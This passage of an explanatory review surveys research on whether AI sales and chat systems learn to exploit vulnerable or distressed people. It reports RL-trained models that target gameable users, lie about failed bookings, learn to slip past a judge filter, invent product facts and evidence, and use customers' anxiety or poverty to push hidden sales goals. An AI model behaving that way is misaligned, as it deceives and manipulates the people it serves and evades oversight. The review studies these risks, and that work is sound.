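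The word "gullible" is a strong hint, so Williams and colleagues also tried removing it. In one test, half the users were gameable, and their profiles differed from the others only in saying that they liked red instead of blue. The model learned to encourage the users who liked red, and did so faster than before, possibly because the word "gullible" had made it behave more cautiously. This is an example of Calo's point about patterns that nobody needs to understand. In another test, the profiles and opening messages were identical, so the model could tell users apart only by talking to them. Although it gained nothing by targeting users who weren't gameable, it behaved harmfully in 20% of conversations with them, compared with 75% of those with gameable users.

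These experiments are good evidence for the second of the four steps, learning to use a vulnerability, when a usable signal exists. They are much weaker evidence for the first, because the researchers wrote the vulnerability into the users, and a favourite colour that perfectly separates two groups is a far cleaner signal than anything in a shop's data. The reward was also approval rather than a purchase, and conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the team tried up to ten exchanges, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much further.

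### Safety training and filtering

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to keep mixing standard safety examples into the training. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy-talk. They did improve the model's scores on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), so a company that relied on those tests would have thought the problem was getting smaller.

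The tests were poor at detecting the behaviour even without the safety examples. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. General tests contain few prompts that resemble the users the model had learned to target, so they were unlikely to trigger the behaviour.

The second remedy was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations and remove any it considered harmful before they could influence training. This often helped, but in one setting it led to behaviour that was harder to spot. Users asked the chatbot to book a flight, a hotel or a ticket, and the booking software failed without their seeing it. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through when it was trained without the judge, but with the judge it learned to talk users out of the booking instead of lying, for example by asking whether they really wanted to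 visit New York in this weather. A sales agent trained with a similar filter might stop sending false low-stock warnings and learn to send true ones at the worst moment for the buyer.

Reading the model's reasoning wouldn't reliably have exposed the harmful behaviour either. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, that reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

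### Training to win customers

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) is closer to marketing than therapy-talk, where the simulated users weren't buying anything. El and Zou trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. For each product, the model wrote two pitches, and twenty simulated customers with different personalities chose between them. In the first training method, the model learned to imitate the pitch that most customers chose. The second method, called text feedback, also trained it to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

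The summary of the paper reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Those two numbers come from different training methods. "Sales" here also means how often customers preferred the trained model's pitch to the original model's, where 50% would be a tie. The matched results are:

| Model and method | Customers preferring the trained model | Misleading pitches before training | Misleading pitches after training | Relative rise |
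|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, imitation | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 5.7% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14.0% |
| Qwen, imitation | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% | 57.1% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | 39.6% |

The relative rises reflect small absolute increases. The test set had 1,024 products, and training added about one to five misleading pitches to a starting total of about 9 or 23. Any one of these differences could easily be due to chance. The study's findings are more credible because misrepresentation rose in all four cases, and did so again when El and Zou repeated the work with a second simulated audience. The Qwen results fit the idea of a bargain poorly, since that model became more misleading and gained almost nothing in return.

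The misleading claims are mundane. The original model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material. After training with text feedback, the pitch praised the case's soft and flexible silicone, which the product description never mentioned.

El and Zou ran similar experiments on election messages and social media posts. The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% increase in the share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation, from 1.66% to 4.79%. Disinformation in Llama's posts fell by 28.9% under the same training. With the second audience, encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly on average. The result for misrepresentation in sales was more robust than most of the others.

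The study also included real people, who said which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained Llama model's text over the original model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, very close to the simulated result. So at least some of what the model learned from simulated customers carried over to people. But the raters spent no money and had no product to compare with the claims. El and Zou accept that real customers might know enough to punish invented facts.

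Each pitch in this study went to all twenty customers, so the model could not single anyone out. The study therefore supports a different part of the worry than the therapy-talk experiment does, namely that competition for customers can make a model less honest with all of them.

### Rewarding belief change

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, measured dishonesty more precisely by using a setting where every true fact is on a list. They used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. One model plays a prosecutor with a fixed set of evidence, and another plays a juror and states the probability that it would convict. After three rounds, the prosecutor's reward is the juror's final probability minus the starting one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. If a stubborn juror starts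 at 0.1 and the prosecutor raises this to 0.9, the prosecutor receives 0.8 before the bonus.

With the stubborn juror, training raised the average gain in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for a model with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and from 0.37 to 0.86 for one with eight billion. The number of different misaligned strategies per trial rose by more than 25%. Fabricated claims rose more than fourfold, from about one per trial to more than six. In one case about a stolen bag of clothes, the trained prosecutor cited surveillance video from a pub.

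The behaviour also carried over to a task much closer to marketing, persuading a buyer to come and view a house. After the trials, the model made up considerably more about houses, even though it had not been trained on them.

Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 conversations to see which of 42 strategies were linked with belief change, allowing for cases and prompts that made persuasion easier. Three misaligned strategies had some of the strongest links: distorting real evidence, inventing evidence, and "belief coercion", which means telling the juror what to believe. Some honest strategies, including logical argument, also did well. These correlations don't prove that each strategy caused the change. Honest and dishonest strategies received the same reward for the same result, so training could favour whichever ones the model happened to find first.

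This result comes partly from the juror's instructions, which said that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was always true. A juror who believes this can't reject invented evidence. Telling the juror what probability to assign may also work better on a language model than on a person. Unlike the juror, shoppers know that sellers exaggerate, but they often can't check what a sales chatbot tells them about a product, just as the juror couldn't check the prosecutor's evidence.

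The list of misaligned strategies is also narrower than critics of marketing would want. Wei and colleagues count scarcity, time pressure and appeals to guilt or fear as acceptable persuasion, so a countdown clock or a discount that expires at midnight would not count as misaligned. The study may therefore miss much of the pressure that matters most for people in distress.

### Guidance and penalties

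Before training began, including a full list of permitted and forbidden strategies in the models' instructions reduced the smaller model's use of misaligned strategies by 6.2% and the larger model's by 13.8%. This improvement soon faded during training. Sometimes a model correctly identified in its notes what the rules prohibited, then did it in its argument to the juror.

The most effective combination gave the model the list of rules, trained it on 614 honest example conversations by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, and then trained it with a penalty of 0.3 for each kind of misaligned strategy it used. Misaligned strategies fell by 72.1% for the smaller model and 60.5% for the larger one. Without the example conversations, the reductions were 56.7% and 55.3%. However, these models gained much less persuasiveness than the ones rewarded for belief change alone.

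The penalty works like the charge for harm in the earlier online shop example. A forbidden strategy is worth using only if it raises the juror's belief by more than 0.3. But the penalty applies only once to each kind of strategy, so fabrications after the first add no further penalty. This may partly explain why distortion was harder to remove than coercion.

Wei and colleagues also trained the models to recognise fabricated claims. The models became almost perfect at this but still used about as many misaligned strategies as before.

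A single model played the juror, imposed the penalties and scored the results, so the prosecutor may have merely learned to evade that model. Human reviewers agreed with its verdicts on misaligned strategies 95% of the time, but they checked only 30 conversations. A real advertising system that used penalties, as some proposals discussed later would require, would also need a way to detect the behaviour it penalised. Detecting an invented fact is much easier than detecting that a message reached someone at a bad moment.

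### Larger models and hidden instructions

These models were all small by 2026 standards. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, and Wei and colleagues found it in a model with 14 billion.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, an independent team, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), found something similar in bargaining. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model to maximise its profit when haggling over goods such as rice and soap. It got better deals and became less honest about its price limits. Models without this training also tried to mislead the other side, but this didn't get them better prices. It is therefore risky to infer that a system's behaviour is profitable just because the behaviour occurs.

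*Learning to Sell* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a 30-billion-parameter model that sold several products to simulated buyers. Training raised the model's share of the available gains from trade from 31% to 59%. GPT-5.4, a much more powerful general model, managed 40% without the training. The trained model closed fewer deals, 81% instead of 90%. The result shows that sales training can still greatly change the behaviour of a model that size, though driving a harder bargain isn't deception.

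For newer models, there is more evidence about instructions than about training. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models a hidden sales goal and had them respond to scripted customers who mentioned something about their situation. In one case, a passenger with very little money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher from an airline. With no sales goal, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it cited her lack of money as a reason to take it.

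Jiang and colleagues compared each such customer with an otherwise identical one who said the opposite, for example that they felt calm rather than too anxious to think straight. Plainly instructing nine open models to pursue the goal increased how often they used the customer's situation to push it, by 6.7 percentage points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. The difference was 10.4 points for customers short of money. Having nobody to talk to made no difference, and customers who knew little about the subject were exploited less than those who knew more. Of the 15 models tested, 12 used distress or money trouble to push the goal.

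One of the newest models, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of replies under any version of the instructions. A model can therefore resist this kind of instruction, at least when nobody has trained it to sell. Jiang and colleagues didn't train any of the assistants, so their study doesn't show whether that resistance would last through thousands of rounds of training that rewards sales.

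Promising a model a reward in its instructions is a poor substitute for training it on that reward. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that describing incentives to leading models had no effect on how much they manipulated, although other changes in framing made a large difference. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, the assistant pushed more when it was offered points for a sale, but the same prompt also told it to think about what the customer feared, so the points may not explain the increase.

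### Simulated and real customers

Simulated customers are known to resist less than real ones, and this bias affects all the training results. For *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. A language model predicted the customer's next reply at chosen points in each conversation, and Chen compared the predictions with the real replies. The predictions closely matched the replies of customers who eventually paid. Customers who didn't pay showed resistance in 25.1% of their real replies but only 13.5% of the simulated ones. After a sales pitch, simulated customers considered the offer 75% of the time and real ones 45%. Telling the simulator that the customer could lose interest didn't solve the problem.

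Pressure therefore looks more profitable in simulation than it is, and a model trained there may learn to use more of it than would be profitable with real customers. This makes the training experiments less reliable for predicting what a system that learns from real sales would do. It also creates a risk, because companies can train their sales agents on simulated customers too. An agent that learned to push too hard in training would do the same with real customers, at least until it was corrected using sales data.

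The largest test with real customers had more reassuring results. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes Javo, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Part of the training favoured replies that came before a booking or another sign of progress. Between May and September 2026, 100 websites randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to Javo, another AI agent, human sales staff or no agent. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent. Auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's turns and forbidden pressure tactics in 0.01%, and customers did not return a larger share of their purchases.

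Javo's training included 34,000 examples of obeying limits, such as not inventing discounts, and a filter checked prices and policies before customers saw them. Removing those examples raised its score on a sales test with simulated customers only slightly, from 7.01 to 7.13. Javo also learned from a fixed set of past conversations, so it had no chance to try new tactics on customers and keep the ones that worked, which was the process that produced targeting in therapy-talk.

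Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, and the study had no independent statistical review. The trial left out sites that sell age-restricted products, and the agent didn't try to infer anyone's health or financial hardship. The trial measured returns and complaints but not distress, and it reported them as averages over millions of visitors, so harm to a small group would hardly show.

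## Prediction studies: can a system tell who is distressed?

In the training experiments, researchers decided which simulated users were vulnerable and gave the model some way to identify them. A real advertising system would have to infer who is vulnerable from posts, messages, purchases and times of day. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied for over a decade how well such data reveal people's mental states, mostly hoping to help doctors find patients earlier. Few of them had advertising in mind, but their results are the best evidence on the first of the four steps.

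### Facebook posts and medical records

For *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* (2018), Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues asked patients at the emergency department of one large city hospital for access to their Facebook posts and medical records. Of the 683 patients in the study, 114 had a recorded diagnosis of depression. The researchers compared each of them with five patients without one, using only posts written before the date of the diagnosis.

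Researchers usually measure such a model by its AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen depressed person than to a randomly chosen person who isn't depressed. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The Facebook model's AUC was 0.69, or 0.72 with posts from the last six months before the diagnosis, which is about as good as screening questionnaires when researchers check them against medical records. About three months ahead of the diagnosis, its AUC was 0.62.

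Patients later diagnosed with depression used "I", "me" and "my" more than the comparison group did, and wrote more about crying and missing people. They also wrote more about hospitals, pain and surgery, so the model may partly have detected physical illness. The researchers trained it on nine tenths of the patients and tested it on the rest, in rotation, but never tested it on patients from another hospital. Doctors miss many cases of depression, so some of the comparison group were probably depressed too.

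*Head versus heart* found that loneliness was harder to predict from Facebook language than depression. The predictions had a correlation of 0.20 with people's loneliness scores and 0.31 with their depression scores, where 1 would be a perfect match.

### What people tell chatbots

Some people tell a chatbot directly how they are. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The same share show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Gross and van Kolfschooten, in *Advertising to the distressed*, put ChatGPT's audience at 800 million weekly users, which would mean about 1.2 million people in each of the first two groups and 560,000 in the third.

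OpenAI warns that these numbers could change materially as its methods improve, and that some users appear in more than one group. The numbers are based on what people wrote, not on a doctor's assessment, and they exclude anyone who is distressed but doesn't say so. They are still evidence that OpenAI already runs software that looks for such conversations, in this case to make ChatGPT respond more safely.

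Most distress is less explicit. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) used the chat histories of 766 volunteers from the US, the UK and Canada, who also filled in a standard eight-question depression questionnaire. A quarter scored 10 or more, the threshold for moderate symptoms. The best model, which counted categories of words in the users' messages, had an AUC of only 0.59. It identified 49% of these higher scorers, and 34% of the people it flagged were higher scorers, compared with 25% of the whole sample. The researchers called this too weak for screening, and they tested the model only on the same pool of volunteers.

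Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) got a much better result in *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*. They adapted a language model with 27 billion parameters to predict a user's score on a similar questionnaire from their first week of messages to Ash, a mental-health chatbot. The study had 3,953 users, and the model reached an AUC of 0.88 on 422 of them whose data was not used in training.

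But 82% of Ash users in the study scored above the threshold for depression, and people go to such an app to talk about their mood and sleep. The model tended to predict symptoms for everyone, and it put only one of the 29 test users with minimal symptoms in the right category. Tieleman and colleagues all work for the company that makes Ash, and they didn't test the model on users of any other service. An advertising system in a general chatbot mostly processes conversations about recipes and spreadsheets, so its task is closer to the one Sehgal and colleagues studied, though a stronger language model might infer more from the same histories.

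### Sleep and betting records

Signs of mania can also show up in how people sleep. Halabi, Alda and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Monitoring for Detecting Hypomanic Symptoms in Bipolar Disorder*, followed 178 Canadian patients who rated their own symptoms every week and wore a ring that tracks sleep and activity. The analysis covers the 43 whose ratings showed at least one period of hypomania, a milder form of mania. A model distinguished these periods from stable ones with an AUC of 0.91, and did equally well using sleep data alone. Of the periods it flagged, 66% were hypomanic.

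The task was easier than real monitoring because Halabi and colleagues left out periods of depression and periods that fitted neither category. The model also recognised patients' current state rather than forecasting a later one, and the researchers tested it only on patients from the same two hospitals. When they lowered the symptom threshold and retrained it, its accuracy hardly changed, but the new scores barely correlated with the old ones for the same periods. That makes it hard to say what the model was detecting.

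An earlier study by the same group did find warning signs in sleep and activity before hypomania began. This makes it broadly plausible that mania can be predicted before clinical symptoms, as a computer scientist told Tufekci. But the published evidence comes from rings worn by diagnosed patients, while the computer scientist's story was about social media posts. *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder* describes another large study in which the best predictor of hypomania, with an AUC of 0.85, was heart rate, which few advertisers have data on.

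Gambling companies, by contrast, already hold the relevant data. For *Predicting problem gambling among online sports and race bettors*, Heirene, Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,470 customers of two Australian betting sites and linked their answers to their account records. Using those records, a model distinguished customers who scored 8 or more on a standard problem-gambling questionnaire from those who scored 1 to 7, with an AUC of about 0.75. Thirty days of records worked as well as six months. Adding survey answers, such as how many betting accounts a person had, raised the AUC to as much as 0.85.

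For earlier work on online casino players, *Use of artificial intelligence within the gambling field* reports similar results, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.67 for two methods. The models predict customers' own reports, which may understate the problem, and *Online Gambling Detection Systems* notes that such studies use proxies like these rather than clinical diagnoses. The Australian data also come from only two sites, so they don't show how the model would perform elsewhere.

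The most useful signals in the Australian accounts were age, deposits per active day, average stake and days since the last bet. A marketing system would probably use much the same data to find a betting site's most valuable customers, so the company could detect vulnerable customers without trying to.

### Too weak for a doctor, good enough for an advertiser

A psychiatrist would find an AUC of 0.7 or 0.8 disappointing. To see how useful that accuracy could be to a seller, consider an invented example in which 50 people in an audience of 1,000 are distressed, and a detector correctly flags 70% of them but wrongly flags 20% of the rest.

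| | Distressed | Not distressed | Total | Share distressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35 | 190 | 225 | 15.6% |
| Not flagged | 15 | 760 | 775 | 1.9% |
| Everyone | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5.0% |

The detector is useless for diagnosis, since more than five out of six people it flags are not distressed. But distressed people are three times as common in the flagged group as in the whole audience. In the earlier example of the online shop, the urgent message sold more in any group where more than one person in nine was buying compulsively. If the distressed people here are compulsive buyers, their share of the flagged group is well above that threshold. The 190 mistaken flags cost the shop only some sales.

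The same detector makes a poor protective filter. A shop that used it to switch off the urgent message would still show that message to 15 of the 50 distressed people. The shop could catch 45 of the 50 by flagging more people, but if the scores follow bell curves, it would also wrongly flag over 400 others. A company that loses sales on each of them will be reluctant to do that.

This hypothetical detector is better than most of the real ones. If its scores were normally distributed, its AUC would be about 0.83. The next table shows how three of the real models would perform in the same audience if each kept its accuracy from its own study and wrongly flagged 20% of the people who weren't distressed.

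| Model | AUC | Distressed people caught, of 50 | Share of flagged group distressed | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting accounts (Heirene and colleagues) | 0.75 | 27 | 12% | 2.5 times |
| Facebook posts (Eichstaedt and colleagues) | 0.69 | 22 | 10% | 2.1 times |
| ChatGPT histories (Sehgal and colleagues) | 0.59 | 15 | 7% | 1.5 times |

The betting model would narrowly pass the shop's test of one in nine, and the Facebook model would narrowly fail it. A seller could flag only the people with the highest scores. If the Facebook model wrongly flagged 5% instead of 20%, about 15% of its flagged group would be distressed, but it would find only nine of the 50 distressed people. The ChatGPT model would pass only if it flagged just a few people in every thousand. The commercial value of weak detectors therefore varies a good deal, and some are worth very little.

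Rarer states are even harder to detect. If 0.15% of people are planning suicide, a detector with the invented error rates would flag about 200 people in every thousand, of whom about one would be planning suicide. OpenAI makes the same point by comparing its own detection with a medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

### No label needed

These studies all train a model to predict a label, such as a diagnosis or a questionnaire score. An advertising system only needs signals that correlate with buying, and some of those signals may also correlate with distress.

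Late-night use is an example. In the study by Sehgal and colleagues, people with more depressive symptoms had 14.2% of their ChatGPT conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7% for the others. If people awake at those hours respond better to countdown clocks, an optimising system will show them more countdown clocks. Nurses on night shifts will get them too, and the system will continue only while the late-night group as a whole keeps buying. An engineer who searched the system's data for the word "depressed" would find nothing, which also complicates the legal question of whether the company holds health data.

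The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the public consultation on the Digital Fairness Act* describes how this could lead to a system that adjusts its tone, timing or discounts when a person seems stressed or tired. Gross and van Kolfschooten worry that someone who talks to a chatbot about insomnia will see advertisements for sleep supplements. The second case is ambiguous because the product claims to address a problem the person has named, so ordinary relevance-based advertising would produce the same advertisement. Neither piece measures how often these things happen. Facebook's 2017 document on teenagers' emotions, covered later, bears more directly on what companies have done.

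The prediction studies measured who was distressed but not who bought anything, so they can't show that signals of distress also predict sales.

### Outside the training sample

Sceptics argue, with good reason, that even the modest accuracy reported in these studies is too high. *Passive Sensing for Mental Health Monitoring Using Machine Learning* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies that used phones and wearable devices. Half had about 60 participants or fewer, and only one tested its model on data from outside the original study. A model trained on hundreds of possible signals from 60 people will find patterns that hold only for those people.

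Accuracy usually falls when researchers test models on data from a different source. Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, trained language models to sort social media posts into depression, anxiety, stress and none of these. The models had an AUC of about 0.98 on posts from the same collection, but only about 0.60 on Twitter and between 0.64 and 0.69 on Reddit, excluding one model whose developers had already trained it on the whole Reddit collection. Part of the drop comes from the labels. The Twitter and Reddit posts were labelled for emotions, and the researchers counted sadness as depression and anger as stress, so the task was somewhat different too.

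Other studies also found limits to these predictions. *OAK-Mind* (2026) reports that predicting depression from phone location worked substantially worse in a large, varied sample than in a small group of students. Tieleman and colleagues cite a model trained on White users' Facebook posts. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.39 with depression scores among White users but only 0.13 among Black users. *Modeling Short-Term Symptom Changes and Behavioral Subtypes of Depression and Anxiety* studied mostly healthy people, much like an ordinary advertising audience, and found that phone data improved only modestly on predictions from their earlier symptoms. *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data* found that phone and wearable data improved daily predictions for some people but not for others.

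This is a strong objection to buying a ready-made depression detector and running it on a shop's customers. It is weaker against a large platform, which trains its model on the same people who will see the advertisements and updates it as they respond. Pall and Yadav found that a little extra training on the new platform, with 625 labelled Reddit posts or 286 tweets, raised the AUC by 0.22 on average. An advertising platform gets far more feedback than that from each day's clicks and sales. A protective filter gets no such feedback, because nobody tells the company when the filter has missed a customer who was ill.

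## Experiments on people: does tailoring a message make it more persuasive?

Knowing that a customer is anxious helps a seller only if anxious customers respond best to a different message from everyone else. Researchers test this by giving some people a message tailored to them and others a generic or mismatched one, then comparing what they think, what they say they would buy, or what they do. AI-written messages persuade people in these experiments, but researchers still dispute how much tailoring adds, and most estimates are small.

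### Personality-matched advertisements on Facebook

The best-known field test is by Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*. They couldn't give millions of Facebook users a personality test, so they inferred personality from Likes, the pages and topics that users had marked as interests. An existing database linked some users' Likes to their test scores. For example, liking *Stargate* was associated with introversion, and liking "Making People Laugh" with extraversion.

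In the largest of the three campaigns, a British beauty retailer advertised for a week to women whose Likes suggested that they were introverted or extraverted. Each group saw some advertisements written for introverts and some written for extraverts. The campaign reached 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases. Women who saw an advertisement that matched their presumed personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy as women who saw a mismatched one.

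Matched advertisements led to about 15 purchases per 100,000 women reached, compared with about 10 for mismatched ones, or one extra purchase for every 19,000 women. But they got no more clicks than mismatched ones. Part of the gap in purchases may also come from the wrong message putting people off, because the comparison was with a mismatched advertisement rather than a generic one.

The other two campaigns gave weaker support. One advertised a crossword app to people high or low in openness, a trait that involves preferring novelty to convention. Among people low in openness, 0.96% installed the app after a matching advertisement and 0.41% after a mismatched one. Among people high in openness, the matching advertisement did slightly worse, at 0.48% against 0.54%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other campaign, for a puzzle game, compared a message written for introverts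 with the company's usual one. The new message did better, but the campaign did not test it on extraverts, so it may have done better partly because it was a better advertisement for anybody.

### How delivery optimisation spoils the comparison

In 2018 Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson published a reply arguing that these campaigns were not true experiments, because Facebook's delivery system, and not chance, had decided which users saw which advertisement. Gordon later studied the problem with four researchers employed by Meta. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, explain how it arises even in Meta's A/B tests, which do begin with a random split:

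1. An advertiser enters two advertisements, A and B.
2. Meta randomly makes some users eligible for A and others eligible for B. At this point the two groups are alike.
3. Delivery optimisation then works within each group, using Meta's predictions of who will respond to that group's advertisement.
4. A therefore reaches the users in its group who seem likely to respond to A, and B reaches the users in its group who seem likely to respond to B.
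5. Meta counts conversions among the users who saw each advertisement. Those users now differ in who they are as well as in what they saw.

An invented example shows how misleading the result can be. Suppose 2% of a shop's regular customers and 0.5% of newcomers will buy something no matter which advertisement they see. If regulars make up 80% of the people who see advertisement A but only 40% of those who see B, 1.7% of the people who see A will buy, compared with 1.1% for B. A appears to sell over 50% more, although the wording made no difference.

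Burtch and colleagues measured how common such imbalances are between the groups in A/B tests. They compared the groups on age, gender, type of phone and similar characteristics, and on 72 numbers that Meta's advertising models use to summarise each user. Across 181,890 tests, 22% of the differences were larger than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful gap. The imbalance disappeared when tests had identical settings for audience, budget, bidding and placement, but only three tests in the sample met the strictest standard. A search through two years of records found 17 more.

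Meta also offers "lift tests", which avoid the problem. A random control group goes through the same delivery process as everyone else, but just before the advertisement would appear, the system replaces it with the next best one. In 3,204 lift tests, only 0.16% of the differences passed the same threshold. A lift test also shows whether a campaign changed what people did, which an A/B test can't show because it has no group that goes without the advertisements.

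Meta regards the imbalance in A/B tests as intentional, since advertisers want to know how a campaign will do once the delivery system is choosing its audience. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) also advises advertisers to keep using such tests to predict which advertisement will do best on the same platform with the same settings. Most platform tests don't separate the effect of the words from the effect of the choice of audience. That may not matter to a seller, but it means the tests can't show whether tailored words change behaviour.

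The objection is serious for Matz and colleagues, but it does not rule out an effect of tailoring. If Facebook had found better customers for one of the retailer's advertisements, that advertisement would have done better with introverts and extraverts alike, and comparing matched with mismatched pairs would largely have cancelled this out. To produce the result, the delivery system would have had to find better customers for the introverted advertisement among introverts and for the extraverted one among extraverts. It could have done this because it makes a separate prediction for every pairing of user and advertisement. In the crossword campaign, 18,210 people low in openness saw the matching advertisement and only 8,926 saw the other, so chance alone clearly did not determine who saw which advertisement. The purchases are therefore only suggestive evidence that tailoring works.

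### Debates and political conversations

Researchers who run their own experiments can control who receives which message, but they can usually measure only opinions. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated for about ten minutes against either another participant or GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. In half the debates, the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

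When GPT-4 had the personal data, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people without the data. This means that, leaving out ties, GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent 64.4% of the time. But this comparison both replaces a human with an AI and adds the data. GPT-4 without the data raised the odds by 21.9%, which was not statistically significant. Human debaters were no more persuasive when they had the data.

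Isolating the effect of tailoring requires comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it. The odds were 48.7% higher with the data, and the original paper reported this as significant. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* (September 2026) because of a calculation error. The corrected range runs from 2.9% lower odds to 127.6% higher. With 150 debates in each of the two conditions, the experiment could have detected only a large effect, so tailoring may have helped a lot, a little or not at all.

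An earlier experiment by Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had found that political messages GPT-4 tailored to people's demographics were no more persuasive than untailored ones. Using more attributes, or different ones, made no difference. Both kinds of message were persuasive, and one possible explanation is that the best argument for a policy is much the same for nearly everyone. Another is that GPT-4's output didn't accurately reflect what people in each group believe. When two critics warned against reading too much into the result, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*. They had tested only one model and one way of prompting it, and thought later work might well find an advantage.

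Hackenburg then helped to run a much larger study, which did find an effect of tailoring, though a tiny one. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* that December, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. In each persuasive conversation, one of 19 language models argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a scale of 0 to 100, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

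The team tried three ways of personalising messages. In the first, they gave the model the person's starting opinion and reasons for it. In the second, they trained models on conversations that came with this information and nine further facts, such as age and party. In the third, they used another model with the same data to pick the most persuasive reply from several candidates. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the change in opinion (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and none of the methods added more than one point in any experiment.

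Other changes increased persuasion far more than tailoring did. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 points, and telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29. Having a second model choose the most persuasive reply, without any personal data, added 2.32 points for open models but only 0.63 for commercial ones. These changes also made the models less accurate, much as training models to make sales or change beliefs made them less honest with simulated users.

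This is the best evidence available against the idea that personal data make AI much more persuasive, but the models without personal data still read and answered what each participant wrote. The 0.43 points therefore measure only what personal data add to a conversation that already responds to the person. Talking to GPT-4o changed opinions by 2.94 points more than reading a 200-word message from it. Some of that difference may come from the model adapting to the person, and some may come from the length of the conversations, which averaged nine minutes. A sales chatbot without access to a customer's browsing history could still learn a lot about her if she explains why she can't sleep.

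### Advertisements and charity appeals

Experiments with products have found somewhat larger effects, mostly on what people say they would do. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, a 2024 paper by Matz and others, people saw AI-generated advertisements for an iPhone. Someone one standard deviation more extraverted was willing to pay about $33 more after seeing the advertisement written for extraverts. The equivalent for openness was $19, which was not statistically significant. The analysis controlled for how much each person liked the advertisements in general, so the result doesn't just reflect extraverts being keener on phones.

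Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, address vulnerability more directly, because one trait they targeted was neuroticism, a tendency to feel anxious, upset or overwhelmed. They showed 400 people in the United States a one-line advertisement for an invented phone. Either GPT-3.5 or a person had written it for readers high in openness or neuroticism. Participants rated the phone and their intention to buy it from 1 to 5, then took a personality test.

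| Advertisement | Intention to buy, readers with the trait | Intention to buy, other readers | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, written for openness | 4.14 | 3.69 | 0.02 |
| Human, written for openness | 4.33 | 3.68 | 0.05 |
| AI, written for neuroticism | 3.77 | 4.15 | 0.27 |
| Human, written for neuroticism | 3.74 | 4.00 | 0.54 |

Meguellati and colleagues interpret the top half as a benefit of personalisation, and suggest that neurotic people may be wary of messages that touch on their anxieties. But each row compares different people looking at the same advertisement. People high in openness may like any new phone more, and people high in neuroticism may like any advertisement less. The results neither support nor rule out the idea that anxious people are easily persuaded to buy by messages written for them.

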